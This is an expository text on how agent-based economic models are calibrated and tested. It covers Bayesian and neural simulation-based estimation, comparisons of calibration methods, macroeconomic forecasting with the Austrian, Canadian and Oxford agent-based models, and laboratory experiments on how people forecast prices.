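The matrix $W$ gives less weight to moments that are estimated less precisely from the data. Suppose the moments are independent. If the simulated kurtosis is 8 and the real one is 10, with a standard error of 4, the gap adds $(2/4)^2=0.25$ to the distance. A gap of 0.02 in a correlation with a standard error of 0.01 adds $(0.02/0.01)^2=4$.

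Econometricians understand the mathematical properties of this method well, and a reader can see which facts the modeller chose to match. But no theory determines which moments to use, and a poor choice loses information. The method gives a single best value, so the modeller has to repeat the estimation on resampled data to learn how uncertain that value is.

Bayesian estimation gives a probability for every possible value. The researcher states a prior distribution $p(\theta)$, which describes what is plausible before seeing the data, and updates it by Bayes' theorem:

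$$p(\theta\mid y)=\frac{p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(y)}$$

The result, $p(\theta\mid y)$, is the posterior distribution. The difficulty is the likelihood $p(y\mid\theta)$, the probability that the model would produce exactly the observed series, because nobody can write it down for most simulations. In 2017 Jakob Grazzini and colleagues proposed an approximation. The researcher simulates the model at $\theta$, smooths the simulated values into a density curve $\tilde f$, and multiplies together the heights of the curve at the observed values:

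$$p(y\mid\theta)\approx\prod_{t=1}^{T}\tilde f(y_t\mid\theta)$$

An algorithm then takes random steps through the parameter values, spending most time where the likelihood times the prior is high. It usually takes hundreds of thousands of steps, and each needs at least one new simulation.

The formula treats the days as independent draws, so shuffling a return series would leave the product unchanged, even though it would destroy any volatility clustering. *Bayesian Estimation of Economic Simulation Models Using Neural Networks* (Platt, 2019) replaced the density curve with a neural network that estimates the probability of each value given the previous three. The estimates were consistently more accurate, but the researcher has to train a new network at every parameter value the algorithm visits, which makes the method too slow for large models.

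Neural posterior estimation avoids this cost by training one network on simulations from across the parameter space. The researcher draws many parameter values $\theta^{(r)}$ from the prior, simulates a series $x^{(r)}$ from each, and trains a network $q_\varphi$ to go backwards from series to parameters:

$$\hat\varphi=\arg\max_\varphi\sum_{r}\log q_\varphi\big(\theta^{(r)}\mid x^{(r)}\big)$$

The network outputs a whole distribution, which it builds by stretching and bending a simple bell curve in a series of reversible steps. The researcher then feeds in the real series to get the posterior, and can do the same for a new series without running more simulations.

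Neural ratio estimation turns the problem into classification. The researcher makes pairs of parameters and series. In half of them the parameters generated the series, and in the other half the researcher has mismatched them at random. A network learns to output $d(x,\theta)$, the probability that a pair is genuine. The optimal classifier satisfies

$$\frac{d(x,\theta)}{1-d(x,\theta)}=\frac{p(x\mid\theta)}{p(x)}=\frac{p(\theta\mid x)}{p(\theta)}$$

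so multiplying the left-hand ratio by the prior gives the posterior. If the network assigns a pair a probability of 0.8, the ratio is 4, and the data have made that parameter value four times as plausible as before. Dyer and colleagues trained a more accurate version that picks the true parameters out of a group.

Both neural methods can also learn their own summaries of the series, so the modeller does not have to choose moments. Training can proceed in rounds, with each round's simulations concentrated on the parameter values that were plausible given the previous round's results.

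### Parameters that prices cannot separate

No method can recover information that the data do not contain. Franke and Westerhoff's equations show this clearly. If every trader is a fundamentalist, the next return is

$$p_{t+1}-p_t=\mu\phi\,(p^*-p_t)+\mu\sigma_f\epsilon^f_t$$

The price change equals price impact $\mu$ times aggressiveness $\phi$ times the gap between fundamental value and price, plus noise with standard deviation $\mu\sigma_f$. If the price is 5 per cent below its fundamental value, it tends to rise by 0.05 per cent whether $\mu=0.01$ and $\phi=1$ or $\mu=0.02$ and $\phi=0.5$. If $\sigma_f$ is 0.752 in the first case and 0.376 in the second, the same random shocks produce identical returns every day. Researchers can therefore estimate the products $\mu\phi$ and $\mu\sigma_f$ from returns, but not the three parameters separately.

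The difference matters for policy. Suppose a regulator limits each day's total order from fundamentalists to one unit. The limit would bind on about 18 per cent of days in the version with low price impact and large orders, but on fewer than 1 per cent in the version with high price impact and small orders. A regulator with only a century of returns from before the limit could not work out which to expect, but one with a record of order sizes could.

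The full model has the same problem. Doubling $\mu$ while halving $\phi$, $\chi$, $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_c$ leaves every price unchanged, provided $\alpha_w$ also doubles in the version with profits. $\beta$ affects the shares only through its products with the $\alpha$ parameters. Dyer and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.01 and $\beta$ to 1, and estimated other parameters. These fixed values are choices of units, so they don't measure market depth or how readily real traders switch.

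Often a parameter affects the data, but too weakly for a short series to estimate it precisely. In one of Dyer and colleagues' tests of the Brock–Hommes model, with $\beta=10$ and 100 observations, the exact posterior was narrow for the two biases and wide for the two trend strengths. They computed this posterior from the model's own equations, so the uncertainty about the trend strengths came from the data, not from an approximation.

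### Testing whether the methods find the right values

The true parameters of a real market are unknown, so researchers test whether estimation methods can recover known parameters from artificial data. Platt (2019) ran such a test in *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods* because most new methods had been published without being compared with competing ones. Platt scored each method by the distance between its estimates and the true values.

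Platt compared Grazzini's Bayesian method with simulated moments and two newer distance measures that compare patterns within the series. Platt paired each of these three measures with two search algorithms. The comparison covered seven tasks, with between one and five unknown parameters, across four models. These were two standard statistical time-series models, a random walk whose behaviour changes abruptly at one date, and the Brock–Hommes model.

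The Bayesian method came closest to the true parameter values in five of the seven tasks. Its advantage was largest in the task with five parameters, where its error was 0.17 and its rivals' errors ranged from 0.65 to 1.04. With two unknown parameters in the Brock–Hommes model, its error was only slightly smaller than that of simulated moments, 0.152 against 0.159, and both methods estimated the trend strength at about 0.75 when the true value was 0.9. With four unknown parameters, it had a larger error than simulated moments and one of the newer measures. A rival had the smallest error in the remaining task, but Platt attributes this to luck because the same measure did far worse with a different search algorithm.

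The other methods failed for two reasons. Some distance measures have large flat regions, so the search stops at an arbitrary point. Others have a clear minimum in the wrong place. Simulated moments, for example, gave very poor estimates of the random walk's volatility before and after its break, because a moment computed from the whole series combines the two periods.

Platt then estimated parameters of the Bank of England's housing model, which has roughly 100. With four unknown, the Bayesian estimates were reasonably close to the true values. With 19 unknown, 11 estimates had errors within 15 per cent of the range searched, which Platt counted as successes. These included the weight that households put on past price growth, which drives the model's cycles. Five of the other eight had errors above 35 per cent. Guessing the middle of every range would have given about six successes if the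 true values were evenly spread, so 11 is a modest result. In most simulations with the 19 estimated values, the distribution of the output also differed detectably from that of the artificial data.

Platt used only one of the model's output series, and using more could have improved the result. But the housing model had generated the data, which made the task easier than any real one, where the model's equations are also wrong to some degree. Platt concluded that Bayesian methods deserved more attention but that no method could yet reliably calibrate a large model.

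A broader comparison, Carrella's *No Free Lunch when Estimating Simulation Parameters* (2021), tested nine estimation algorithms on 41 simulation models. No algorithm was best for all the models, or even for most. Each was best for at least one parameter, and each failed on at least one parameter that the data could identify. The best choice sometimes differed between parameters of the same model. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona describe such comparisons as mostly inconclusive and advise modellers to think harder about which summaries of the data they use. Carrella's results also suggest that modellers should run a recovery test on the model at hand, since an algorithm's success on other models is a poor guide.

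Dyer and colleagues object to Platt's way of scoring because a short series may favour values some distance from the ones that generated it, so that a perfect method would appear to fail. In one of their Brock–Hommes tests, the exact posterior for a trend strength favoured values above the true one of 0.9. They therefore compared each estimated posterior with the exact one using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

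| Test | Grazzini's Bayesian method | Neural posterior estimation | Neural ratio estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brock–Hommes, $\beta=120$ | 0.690 | 0.477 | 0.241 |
| Brock–Hommes, $\beta=10$ | 0.304 | 0.154 | 0.164 |
| Three linked asset prices | 0.364 | 0.099 | 0.107 |

The neural methods were closer in every test and needed far fewer simulations. They used 10,000 simulations in the Brock–Hommes tests, where Grazzini's method used 150,000, and 1,000 in the test with three asset prices, where Grazzini's used a million. The advantage depended partly on letting the networks learn their own summary statistics. When Dyer and colleagues supplied ten hand-picked statistics instead, the neural methods did about as well as Grazzini's on the Brock–Hommes model with $\beta=10$.

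For models without an exact answer, Dyer and colleagues used a check called simulation-based calibration. The researcher draws a parameter value from the prior, simulates a series from it, estimates the posterior, and draws a sample of values from that posterior. The researcher then finds where the original value ranks within the sample. If the posteriors are right, the ranks are spread evenly over many repetitions. Too many high ranks mean the estimates tend to be too low.

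They repeated this 5,000 times on the Franke–Westerhoff model with three unknown parameters. The ranks were mostly even, with slightly too many high ones for $\alpha_w$, the weight on profits. This shows that the neural methods' uncertainty estimates are accurate for series generated by the model itself, but it provides no evidence about real returns, which may come from a different process. Running the same check on Grazzini's method could take around 100 million simulations.

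### Surrogates and gradients

Simulation is usually the slowest part of estimation, so many researchers replace some of it with a surrogate, a fast statistical model trained to imitate the simulation. The modeller runs the simulation at a sample of parameter values, records how well each matches the data, and trains the surrogate to predict the match from the parameters. The surrogate can then screen thousands of new values in very little time. Francesco Lamperti and colleagues brought machine-learning surrogates to agent-based calibration in 2018. In their scheme, the researcher uses the surrogate to pick promising values, runs the simulation to check them, and retrains the surrogate on the results, repeating these steps until reaching a set limit on computation.

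Habtemariam and Lee (2026), in *Machine Learning–Assisted Calibration of Agent-Based Models*, use the surrogate during the search. At each step a search algorithm proposes 50 parameter sets, the surrogate ranks them, and the simulation evaluates only the best 25. Over 50 steps this cuts the number of evaluations from 2,500 to 1,275. They tested 48 combinations of search algorithm, surrogate and distance measure on the Brock–Hommes model and the Island growth model, in which firms search for new technologies. They ran each combination five times, with new artificial data each time.

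On the Brock–Hommes model, all 40 combinations with a surrogate were faster than all eight without one, by 37 per cent on average. The best combination recovered the parameters with 20 per cent less error than the best search without a surrogate, but its errors ranged from 0.09 to 0.50 across the five runs. Across all combinations, no surrogate significantly improved average accuracy, and the two simplest significantly worsened it under one search algorithm.

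The best combination reduced the error on the Island model by 64 per cent, but this figure is hard to interpret because the error measure adds up the parameter errors without rescaling them. A mistake in the initial number of firms, which can range from 10 to 100, therefore counts for far more than a mistake in a probability. The best combination also differed between the two models, much as in Carrella's comparison.

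A surrogate can be useful even if it predicts poorly. The second-best combination on the Brock–Hommes model used a linear surrogate whose predictions were worse than guessing the average every time. It still helped because the search used only its ranking of the candidates.

Calibration can also take fewer simulations if the model is differentiable, meaning that the computer can calculate how the output would change if each parameter changed slightly. These calculations show which way to adjust the parameters. *Some challenges of calibrating differentiable agent-based models* (Quera-Bofarull, Dyer and colleagues, 2023) describes some of the difficulties. Agents make discrete choices, such as whether to buy, which have no slope, so the programmer has to replace them with smooth approximations. The standard technique also records every operation, which would take 5 terabytes of memory for an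 epidemic model of all 53 million people in England over 300 steps. An alternative needs 18 gigabytes but has to run the model once for each parameter.

The Brock–Hommes model has smooth equations, but exact slopes did not at first help the search for its parameters. Each price depends on all the earlier ones, so a parameter's effect accumulates through the whole history, and the estimated slopes varied wildly from run to run. The search improved greatly when the researchers ignored the effects that pass through earlier prices, which made the slopes slightly wrong but much steadier.

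### Choosing between rules

The modeller chooses the equations for fundamentalists and chartists, and these methods all estimate only the parameters in them, such as $\phi$ and $\chi$. If real traders behave in some other way, the method of simulated moments still returns best-fitting values and a neural network still returns a posterior, which may be narrow and look convincing.

Franke and Westerhoff held a model contest to see which version of the switching rule fits best. They estimated each version by the method of simulated moments, using moments that reflect the stylised facts of a stock index's daily returns. They then compared the versions by the weighted distance between simulated and real moments, and by how often, over many simulations, all of a simulation's moments fell within ranges derived from the real data. Versions with herding did well, as long as they also contained a force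 to restrain it.

The contest is stronger evidence than a single good fit, because the other versions were fitted to the same data and did worse. But all the versions came from the same family and had the same two strategies. The contest also compared them on the moments used to estimate them, so it counts as calibration and not validation. Evidence that people switch between strategies has to come from elsewhere, such as laboratory markets where experimenters record each person's forecasts.

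A stricter comparison would test each version on data not used to fit it. Choi and Choi report that financial modellers have rarely done this. Most built their models to explain markets rather than forecast them, and new regulations or trading technology can make an old calibration obsolete. Traders may also exploit any predictable pattern until it disappears, so a model could describe past behaviour correctly and still forecast badly.

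## Macroeconomic models tested by forecasting

Economists have recently begun to test agent-based models of whole economies by forecasting with them, which stock market modellers rarely do. They set up a model to match a country's economy in a particular quarter, run it forward, and compare the result with what happened next. Earlier agent-based models mostly described a generic economy, so modellers could not test them in this way. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) presented what they believe is the first agent-based model that can compete with standard forecasting models.

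### A simulated Austria

The model has one agent for every person, firm and public body in Austria, which makes about 8.9 million people and more than half a million firms in 62 industries. Each step covers a quarter. It begins with a forecast of total output and inflation, which every firm and household makes with the same simple equation, a first-order autoregression or AR(1). For output $Y$ the equation is

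$$\log Y^{e}_{t}=\alpha\,\log Y_{t-1}+\beta$$

where $Y^{e}_{t}$ is expected output. The agents re-estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ every quarter from the history so far. They don't understand the economy they live in, but they learn the best forecast that so simple an equation can give.

Firms use these forecasts to estimate their future sales, costs and profit margins, and set output and prices accordingly. Each industry uses fixed amounts of labour, machinery and materials per unit of output. Households spend a fixed share of their expected income on consumption, 94 per cent in the version for late 2010. They choose sellers at random, with better odds for large sellers and those with low prices, and keep their money if the sellers have run out. One bank lends to firms at the central bank's interest rate plus a fixed markup. It refuses loans that would leave a firm too deep in debt or the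 bank's own capital below 3 per cent. A firm whose debts exceed its assets goes bankrupt. Its workers then lose their wages, and the bank may have to lend less to others.

Poledna and colleagues took nearly all the parameters from official statistics, such as the census, business registers, tax receipts and input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others. They estimated about twenty more from past data, mainly to project exports, imports, government spending, the euro area's economy and the central bank's interest rate. They tuned none of them to make simulated GDP resemble real GDP, so the model can't overfit in the usual way. But the data constrain some rules only loosely. For example, the 94 per cent share that households spend comes from national totals, so it is right for households as a group, whether or not poor households spend a larger share than rich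 ones.

Expectations drive most of the model's growth. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.004, every firm expects growth of 0.4 per cent and plans to increase production by that much. Households spend the income from the extra production, and the economy grows by 0.4 per cent, as the firms expected. The estimated $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the simulated economy stays near such a path until a shock or a shortage disturbs it.

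### A draw with the standard models

Poledna and colleagues started the model from each of 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019, simulated up to three years ahead 500 times, and averaged the runs. They compared the averages with the forecasts of four rivals:

- an AR(1) for each series, which uses only that series' own past;
- a vector autoregression (VAR), which forecasts eight series together from their latest values;
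- a vector error correction model (VECM), a VAR that also assumes some of the series return to a stable relationship in the long run;
- a DSGE model of Austria and the euro area, of the Smets–Wouters type.

The table gives root mean squared errors, calculated from the percentage differences that the team reports. The errors are roughly percentages of the level of GDP or household consumption.

| Model | GDP, 1 quarter ahead | GDP, 1 year | GDP, 3 years | Consumption, 1 quarter | Consumption, 1 year | Consumption, 3 years |
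|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | 0.45 | 1.78 | 5.83 | – | – | – |
| VECM | 0.40 | 0.77 | 2.06 | – | – | – |
| AR(1) | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.89 | 0.52 | 1.14 | 2.74 |
| DSGE | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.78 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 1.40 |
| Agent-based | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.96 | 0.60 | 1.16 | 2.20 |

For GDP, the VECM forecast best at every horizon, and the AR(1) did slightly better than the agent-based model at one and three years. The agent-based model had about half the VAR's error at three years, but the VAR did unusually badly at that horizon. For consumption, the agent-based model was less accurate than the DSGE model at every horizon and less accurate than the AR(1) over the first year. For investment, it was 4 to 7 per cent worse than the AR(1). Its clearest advantage over the DSGE model was in forecasting interest rates, where the DSGE model's errors were 2.5 to 3 times as large.

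Hardly any of the differences in forecast accuracy for GDP and its components were statistically significant, so no model was clearly better. An earlier version of the work, *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model* (Poledna, Miess and Hommes, 2020), claimed that the model could "in the long run significantly outperform" VAR and DSGE models, but the 2023 version claims only that it can compete with them.

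The simulated firms forecast output with an AR(1) and then try to produce what they expect to sell. Much of the AR(1) forecast therefore carries over into the model's own forecast, which probably explains why the two perform almost equally well.

In another test the team gave the models the actual exports, imports and government spending of the forecast period. This halved the AR(1)'s error for GDP three years ahead, to 1.44, and reduced the agent-based model's error to about 1.26. Having these data therefore mattered far more than the choice between the two models. For consumption one quarter ahead, the agent-based model's error was 30 per cent larger than the AR(1)'s, a significant difference.

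The model can also forecast single industries. Its errors for construction were 8 to 24 per cent smaller than a VAR's, but for real estate they were 39 per cent larger after one quarter and 3.7 times as large after three years. Poledna and colleagues attribute the real estate errors to the way national accountants impute rents, which the model does not simulate.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because Austria's input–output tables appear four to five years late and Poledna and colleagues used final, revised figures. They acknowledge this and say that they mainly wanted to know how well the model fits the Austrian economy.

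### The Canadian and Oxford models

The Bank of Canada extended the Austrian model. Its staff already had two large forecasting models, but according to the working paper *CANVAS* (2022), these were hard to extend with detailed differences between households and firms. In the published version, Hommes, He and colleagues (2025) report forecasts competitive with those of a VAR and a DSGE model, much the same result as in Austria.

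Firms in the Canadian model respond more to their own circumstances, adjusting their growth forecasts and prices to demand for their own product (demand-pull) and changes in their own costs (cost-push). These rules let the Bank trace the causes of inflation. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona summarise one such study, which attributed Canada's inflation after the pandemic first to input costs, then to expectations of further inflation, and finally to demand from other firms as the economy reopened.

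Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues at Oxford, including Farmer, then modelled the 38 mostly rich countries of the OECD in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024). The model has one agent for every thousand real ones. It takes households' incomes, wealth and debts from a European Central Bank survey, firms' and banks' balance sheets from company accounts, and the links between industries from OECD tables. Its households spend different shares of their income, try to keep their consumption steady, and buy or rent homes in a version of the housing market model. Its several banks set interest rates with a statistical formula and limit mortgages by income as well as by property value.

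A firm's decisions start with its expected demand $\bar Q$. This is last quarter's demand $Q_{t-1}$, increased by the growth forecast for its industry, $\gamma_s$, and possibly by a forecast of its own, $\gamma_f$:

$$\bar Q_t=(1+\gamma_s)(1+\phi^{Q}\gamma_f)\,Q_{t-1}$$

The firm then sets its production target as the smallest of four numbers:

$$\hat Y_t=\min\big\{\bar Q_t+\phi^{S}Y_{t-1}-S_{t-1},\;\bar Q_t+\chi^{H}(H_t-\bar Q_t),\;\bar Q_t+\chi^{M}(M_t-\bar Q_t),\;\bar Q_t+\chi^{K}(K_t-\bar Q_t)\big\}$$

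$Y_{t-1}$ is the firm's last output and $S_{t-1}$ its stock of unsold goods, while $H$, $M$ and $K$ are the most it could make with its present workers, materials and machines. Each $\chi$ sets how far the firm lets a shortage limit its plans, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose a firm expects to sell 101 units but has workers for only 95. With the Austrian estimate of $\chi^H=0.53$, it aims for $101-0.53\times 6$, or about 97.8, and so tries to hire. Wiese and colleagues object that firms in the Austrian model plan only for what their past resources allow, which holds back growth.

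The price rule multiplies last quarter's price by up to three factors:

$$P_t=(1+\pi)(1+\phi^{D}\pi^{D})(1+\phi^{C}\pi^{C})\,P_{t-1}$$

where $\pi$ is the common forecast of producer price inflation and $\pi^{D}$ and $\pi^{C}$ are the firm's own demand-pull and cost-push terms, which come from the Canadian model. The parameters $\phi^Q$, $\phi^D$ and $\phi^C$ are switches, either 0 or 1. If the common forecast is 0.5 per cent, demand adds 1 per cent and costs add 2 per cent, a €100 price rises to €103.54 with both switches on and to €100.50 with both off.

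Wiese and colleagues estimated only seven parameters: the three switches, the three $\chi$s and the inventory target $\phi^S$. They used neural posterior estimation and neural ratio estimation to match the average growth of five national series from 1990 to early 2013. They then forecast up to three years ahead from 20 starting quarters between 2013 and 2017. The forecast errors for GDP were 38 to 63 per cent smaller than an AR(1)'s, depending on the horizon and the estimation method. The Austrian model, which they ran on the same countries, had errors 3 to 12 per cent larger than the AR(1)'s for GDP and 12 to 22 per cent larger for consumption, but about 30 per cent smaller for investment. The Oxford model was more accurate overall than the Austrian model in 33 of the 38 countries.

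Gains this large are surprising, given how hard the AR(1) was to beat in Austria, and the comparison included no VAR or DSGE model. Wiese and colleagues also compared the two agent-based models by Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the actual data are under one model than under the other and penalise extra parameters. About 35 per cent of these favoured the Austrian model. Farmer wrote more cautiously in 2025 that such models predict about as well as the best DSGE models, and that whether they can do better "remains an open question". He added that the Oxford team had since found a gap in its model's accounts, because nobody in the model pays for the government's borrowing.

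### The same rules for every country

*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) tests whether one short list of behavioural rules works everywhere, which would make the economist's freedom to choose rules matter less. The model has about 2,000 simulated workers and uses a single input–output table per forecast. Buyers and sellers move their prices by half a per cent a month as they bargain, and employers and job-seekers do the same with wages. Firms aim to hold stocks of inputs worth two and a half months of sales. Workers who notice unmet demand start firms, and firms close when their wealth falls below zero. Jaraiz chose these numbers rather than estimating them, and used the same ones for every country.

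The simulated economy runs for 20 to 25 years, until its flows match the table. It then runs for 12 more months, and its growth over those months is the forecast for the following year. Jaraiz averages a dozen such runs. After corrections for odd entries in several countries' tables, the simulated economy stabilised for 33 of 37 countries.

For Austria from 2011 to 2019, Jaraiz's forecasts of yearly growth missed by 1.22 percentage points on average, against 0.79 for the International Monetary Fund and 0.51 for forecasts by Poledna and colleagues that took exports, imports and government spending as known. In the five "normal" years outside the euro crisis, which Jaraiz emphasises, the average miss was only 0.42 points, but a constant forecast of 2 per cent would have missed by 0.54 and a constant forecast of the model's average, 2.57 per cent, by 0.49. Almost all of the accuracy in those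 years therefore came from getting the average growth rate about right, rather than from predicting how growth differed between years. A forecaster also could not have known beforehand which years would be normal. On the growth figures that Jaraiz lists, a constant forecast of 2 per cent would have missed by about 0.8 points over all nine years, less than the model's 1.22.

The same rules overestimated German growth by an average of 3.7 percentage points a year and French growth by 2.8. Jaraiz attributes the German error to the country's dependence on exports, which the model takes from the table and does not vary with other countries' economies, and proposes linking several countries in one simulation. This may be right, but the Austrian result gives the rules little support when they did badly for Germany and France.

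### A forecast without decisions

On 8 May 2020 an Oxford team, again including Farmer, used a model that included hardly any behaviour to predict that British GDP would fall by 21.5 per cent in the second quarter because of the Covid-19 pandemic. The measured fall was 22.1 per cent. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona report that forecasts by most public and private institutions were less accurate.

The team first estimated how much labour each industry would lose, using American data on how close together people in each occupation work, estimates of who could work from home, and an Italian list of critical industries. It based the fall in demand on a 2006 American study of how a flu epidemic would affect spending. Then it simulated the economy day by day. An industry produced as before unless it ran short of workers, customers or essential inputs. If it did, it cut production, which reduced supplies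 to its customers and orders to its suppliers.

Under the usual fixed recipe, an industry stops producing when any input runs out. The team instead asked industry experts which inputs were essential, meaning that an industry could not do without them for two months. A steel mill needs iron, coke and energy, but can run for a while without management consultants or the company that runs its canteen. A later analysis showed that the forecast's accuracy depended on this change.

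The team took the free parameters, such as how quickly firms fire workers and how households change their spending, from earlier studies or guessed them. Farmer says the output was not very sensitive to them and depended mostly on the starting data, such as inventories and input–output tables. He writes that "in a sense" the model is not even agent-based, since no agents make decisions. The forecast is therefore good evidence about which inputs industries need but almost no evidence about how people behave.

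### Why a good forecast is weak evidence for a rule

The other models also start close to the values they forecast. Poledna and colleagues set up their simulated Austria to reproduce exactly the GDP, spending and industry sizes of the starting quarter. An economy rarely moves far in three months, so even a poor rule for household spending will give a reasonable forecast for the next quarter. Over longer horizons, much of the result comes from outside inputs and the agents' own statistical forecasts.

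Modellers also have little data with which to detect a bad rule. Wiese estimates that the roughly 300 post-war quarters contain only about 500 bytes of information, partly because series such as GDP and employment move together. The decade that Poledna and colleagues used contains only three separate three-year periods, since the forecasts from its 39 starting quarters overlap. This explains why a long-run error half the size of the VAR's was not significant. The test gave a $p$-value of 0.50, so two equally accurate models would show a gap at least that large about half the time.

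Wiese and colleagues get more data by forecasting 38 countries from 20 starting dates, which makes 760 forecasts. But the number of independent tests is much smaller, because the countries share booms and recessions and all the dates fall within five years.

### Swapping one rule at a time

Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona propose testing each assumption by its effect on forecasts, which avoids part of this problem. They borrowed the idea from psychologists, who have begun to compare theories of decision-making by how well they predict choices. In a macroeconomic model, the modeller would replace one rule, for example by letting poor households spend a larger share of their income, and keep the other rules, starting data and outside inputs the same. The modeller would then re-estimate any free parameters, since the old values may suit the old rule, and forecast again from the same dates. Both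 versions start from the same data, so the starting data can't explain a difference in their forecast errors.

Comparing whole models does not isolate the effect of a single rule. The Oxford model, for example, has smaller errors than the Austrian one, but it differs in its households, banks, housing market and firms. Wiese and colleagues came closest to swapping individual rules. They estimated their model separately for all eight on–off combinations of its three switches and kept the one with the smallest error for GDP growth. In all 38 countries, the best version had all three switched off. Firms in this version plan for their industry's expected growth and raise prices by the common inflation forecast, regardless of their own sales and costs.

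This result is useful because it counts against extra detail that seems realistic. But Wiese and colleagues chose between the versions using data from 1990 to early 2013, the same years they used to estimate the other parameters, and judged them on nominal GDP alone. Those years end well before the surge in costs that followed the pandemic, which the Canadian modellers explained with firm-level cost and demand terms. A rule that adds nothing to GDP forecasts in ordinary times may still be needed to understand inflation in a crisis. Swapping rules one at a time can also miss pairs that improve forecasts only when used together.

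Such tests also take a lot of computation. Wiese and colleagues used a million samples to estimate each of the eight versions, so testing 20 rules this way would take 20 million samples for a single country. Better software should help. Their program can run with the Austrian or the Canadian rules, and *BeforeIT.jl* (2025) is designed to make large macroeconomic simulations faster and easier to run.

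None of the eight versions replaced the shared forecast of growth and inflation, although expectations drive growth in both the Austrian and the Oxford models. Replacing that rule would be more informative than replacing most others, and economists already have alternatives to test from laboratory markets, where they have measured how people forecast prices.

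## Forecasting rules estimated from laboratory markets

The Austrian and Oxford models give every firm the same equation for forecasting growth and inflation. To measure how people forecast, an economist needs to know what they expected and what information they had. Market data show neither, but a laboratory experiment can record both. In a learning-to-forecast experiment, people repeatedly forecast a price, and a computer does all the trading based on their forecasts. Economists at the University of Amsterdam have run many of these experiments and estimated a forecasting rule for each participant.

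### Two markets that differ in one sign

*Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2009) compares laboratory markets where higher forecasts raise the price with markets where they lower it. The 78 participants, mostly students, worked in groups of six. In each of 50 rounds they forecast the next price of a good and then saw the actual price, which depended on the group's average forecast. They could see past prices and their own past forecasts, but not one another's. They knew whether higher forecasts would raise or lower the price, but not by how much. A perfect forecast earned half a euro, an error of 3.5 earned three-quarters of that, and an error of 7 or more earned nothing.

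With $\bar p^{e}_t$ as the group's average forecast and $\epsilon_t$ as a little random noise, the two price rules were

$$p_t=60+\tfrac{20}{21}\,(\bar p^{e}_t-60)+\epsilon_t\qquad\text{(positive feedback)}$$

$$p_t=60-\tfrac{20}{21}\,(\bar p^{e}_t-60)+\epsilon_t\qquad\text{(negative feedback)}$$

With positive feedback, as in a stock market, traders who expect a higher price buy more and push the price up. With negative feedback, as in a crop market, farmers who expect a high price plant more, and the larger harvest lowers the price. In both markets the equilibrium price is 60, the only average forecast that matches the resulting price, apart from noise. The slope of price against average forecast has the same size in both markets, so any difference in results must come from its sign.

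The sign of the feedback determines how much a group earns when it agrees on a wrong forecast. If all six people forecast 81, the price is 80 under positive feedback and each earns 98 per cent of the maximum, but under negative feedback the price is 40 and nobody earns anything.

### What simple rules do to the price

Suppose there is no noise, the last price was 50, which is 10 below the equilibrium of 60, and everyone forecasts that the next price will equal the last one. Under positive feedback, the gap shrinks by one twenty-first each round, so the price rises slowly towards 60. Under negative feedback, the gap shrinks at the same rate but changes sign each round, so the price alternates between values above and below 60.

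| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 14 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feedback, everyone repeats the last price | 50 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 53.6 | 54.9 | 57.4 |
| Negative feedback, everyone repeats the last price | 50 | 69.5 | 50.9 | 68.6 | 51.8 | 66.4 | 54.9 | 57.4 |
| Positive feedback, everyone extrapolates the last change | 50 | 50.5 | 51.4 | 52.7 | 54.2 | 63.2 | 67.1 | 55.0 |

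People who use the last price as their forecast under positive feedback are never wrong by more than half a point. Under negative feedback they are wrong by 19.5 points in the first round and earn nothing until round 23, so they have a strong reason to try another rule.

In the last row, everyone expects the latest price change to happen again in full. If $x_t$ is the gap between the price and 60, then

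$$x_t=\tfrac{20}{21}\,(2x_{t-1}-x_{t-2})$$

The price passes 60 in round 8 because everyone expects it to keep rising, peaks at about 67 in round 14 and then falls. Each full cycle takes about 29 rounds, and the swings halve in size from one cycle to the next. If people extrapolated more than 1.05 times the last change, the swings would grow instead. Under negative feedback, full extrapolation would soon make the gap between the price and 60 more than double every round.

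### What the participants did

In the six groups with negative feedback, prices fluctuated widely at first but in most cases settled near 60 within ten rounds. In the seven groups with positive feedback, people's forecasts agreed almost at once, while the price swung slowly around 60 and often had not settled by round 50. In *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, an early account of the experiment, Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004) tested over many spans of rounds whether prices varied randomly around 60, as they would if everyone had rational expectations. The average price differed significantly from 60 in 98.5 per cent of the tests under positive feedback and in 7 per cent under negative feedback. Rational expectations therefore described the average price well only under negative feedback.

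Participants also tended to make the same mistakes, although they could not see each other's forecasts. Heemeijer and colleagues split each group's squared errors into a part shared by the whole group and a part due to differences between its members. Excluding rounds disturbed by obvious slips, such as typing errors, the shared part averaged more than 60 per cent in both kinds of market. With those rounds included, it was 45 per cent under positive feedback and 55 per cent under negative feedback.

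John Muth, who introduced rational expectations in 1961, argued that economists could ignore differences between forecasters as long as their errors were not strongly correlated. Hommes (2011) quotes the passage in *The heterogeneous expectations hypothesis*, a survey of laboratory market experiments. In those experiments the errors were correlated, so they did not cancel out in the average forecast that set the price.

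### The estimated rule

A simple equation describes most participants' forecasts. Person $h$ forecasts

$$p^{e}_{h,t}=\alpha_1 p_{t-1}+\alpha_2\, p^{e}_{h,t-1}+(1-\alpha_1-\alpha_2)\cdot 60+\gamma\,(p_{t-1}-p_{t-2})+\nu_t$$

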